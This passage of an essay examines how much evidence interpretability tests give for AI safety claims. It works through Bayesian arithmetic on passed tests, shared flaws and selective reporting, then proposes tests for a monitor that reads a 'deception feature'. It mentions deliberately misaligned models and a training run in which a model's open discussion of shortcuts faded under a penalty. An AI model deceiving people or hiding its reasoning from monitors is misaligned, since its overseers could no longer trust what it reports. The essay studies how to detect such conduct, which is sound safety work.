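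The tool is most convincing when it suggests a hypothesis researchers can check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's texts suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Researchers can inspect that data whether or not the texts described the model's state correctly.

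Failing to find misalignment is less informative than finding it. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate" misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A monitor that misses half of all deceptive plans can still expose many of them, but if it flags nothing, that is only weak evidence that there are none.

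### How much a passed test should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after it passes a test. Let b be the share of such claims that are true, t the chance that a true claim passes and f the chance that a false claim passes. Then

P(true | pass) = bt / ( bt + (1 − b)f )

Suppose that 30 per cent of safety claims about mechanisms are true, and that an ablation test passes 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. These rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for safety claims, and counts of surviving explanations cannot supply them. Of 100 claims, 27 would be true and pass, and 21 would be false and pass, so a claim that passes has a 56 per cent chance (27/48) of being true. If it also passes a second, independent test, the chance rises to 79 per cent.

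The starting share matters a great deal:

| Share of claims that are true | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% |
| 60% | 82% | 93% |

The last column assumes that false claims that passed the first test are no more likely than other false claims to pass the second. Tests often share flaws that break this assumption. Suppose a shared flaw lets false claims that passed the first test pass the second 60 per cent of the time instead of 30. With b at 30 per cent, a claim that passes both tests then has a 66 per cent chance of being true. If those false claims pass the second test 90 per cent of the time, as true claims do, the second pass adds no evidence and the chance stays at 56 per cent.

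The probe that selected the truthfulness heads and the first edit that seemed to confirm the selection used statistics from the same activations. Wang and Veitch suspected that this could explain the agreement, and the advantage in truthful answers disappeared when they built the edit differently. Two ablations that set a part to zero, or two probes trained on the same prompts, can also share a flaw.

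Selective reporting is worse still. If researchers try five independent tests and publish a claim when it passes any one of them, they will publish 83 per cent of false claims. A published pass then raises the probability that the claim is true only from 30 to 34 per cent.

Passing one strict test can be better evidence for a claim than passing two lenient ones. If only 5 per cent of false claims pass and 90 per cent of true ones still do, a claim that passes once has an 89 per cent chance of being true. In practice, a stricter test may also fail more true claims. Even so, controls such as random networks and searches for damaging combinations are useful because they reduce the share of false claims that pass, which repeating an ordinary ablation does not do.

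### Does the record on architectures carry over?

Most of the eight cases concern components that researchers designed to raise a score. Interpretability researchers have some reason to expect a better record, because explaining mechanisms is their main aim, while designers of new layers often add an explanation as an afterthought. Interpretability researchers also more often patch, remove or edit the parts they describe. The claim that induction heads copy earlier text, one of the two that survived intact, came from this field.

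Benchmark scores reveal some errors in work on architectures. A memory module that does nothing usually won't improve the results, and others can check this by running the model without it. An explanation of a model's internals has no comparable score. If it is wrong, the model still works as before, and the error may stay hidden until someone relies on the explanation. Batch normalization continued to speed up training after its explanation failed, but a deception monitor based on a wrong explanation may fail in the very cases for which its designers needed the explanation.

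Interpretability researchers also now dispute some of their own field's long-lived explanations. Many individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. This was a main reason for developing sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network that supplied much of the early evidence. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the wider argument a working hypothesis, and results from one image network cannot settle what happens in language models. But if he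 is right about InceptionV1, the field relied for years on a wrong explanation of its standard example.

Some researchers are trying to supply the missing score. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (December 2025), describes their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by empirical feedback. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models. In one such task, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the text tool found the cause more often than agents without it.

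Tasks with planted flaws have a known right answer, which is a major improvement, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A good score also supports only a claim about how well a tool performs, because the tool can help investigators for reasons other than the ones its designers give. Méloux and colleagues point out that a usefulness benchmark without a proper control can still produce "dead salmons", or spurious findings.

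Nobody knows how often claims about architecture components fail, so there is no established rate to apply to safety claims about mechanisms. The kinds of error are a better guide. Researchers in both architecture and safety have treated a good score as evidence of a mechanism, tested parts only one at a time, and left out the control that would have shown the same result without the stated cause. Intervening more often helps only when the experiment could have come out differently if the claim were false.

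### Tests for a safety claim

Suppose a developer says that a certain internal feature represents deception, and that a monitor reading it will catch a deceptive model. The evidence above suggests the following tests, with pass marks set in advance:

- The developer states what would count against the claim and which assumptions it needs. Lin and Liu also ask how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.
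- The same method, applied to random networks and to shuffled labels, does not find an equally good "deception feature".
- The feature responds to deception and not to things that usually accompany it. Fiction about liars should not set it off, and deception in polite technical language should.
- Disabling only this feature changes deceptive behaviour, while equally large changes to random features do not. If the best available edit works just as well elsewhere, the developer drops the claim about location.
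- The model cannot deceive by another route when the feature is silent. Testing this requires removing parts in combination and searching for the combinations that break the explanation.
- The monitor catches deception that another team planted without telling the developer how, in models and tasks that played no part in building it.
- The monitor still works after further training, including training that happens to penalise the signal. An internal signal could fade as the open discussion of shortcuts did in Google's run with a misdirected penalty.

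At least two of these tests should come from different teams using different methods, to reduce the chance of a shared flaw.

A claim that training instils a rule needs a different control. For *Model Spec Midtraining*, researchers could train a second model on similar documents of equal length that state different rules, then give both models the same later training. The decisive test compares the models in cases where the rule and the habits in the training examples would lead to different actions. If both models act alike in those cases, the content of the documents did not produce the behaviour.

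Few safety claims could pass all of these tests today, and some of the tests cost too much to run on the largest models. A developer can still use a monitor that has passed only the behavioural tests, as Anthropic does with tools that it does not treat as a primary defence. The developer should claim only the detection rate it measured, state the test conditions, and keep other safeguards that would still work if the explanation were wrong.
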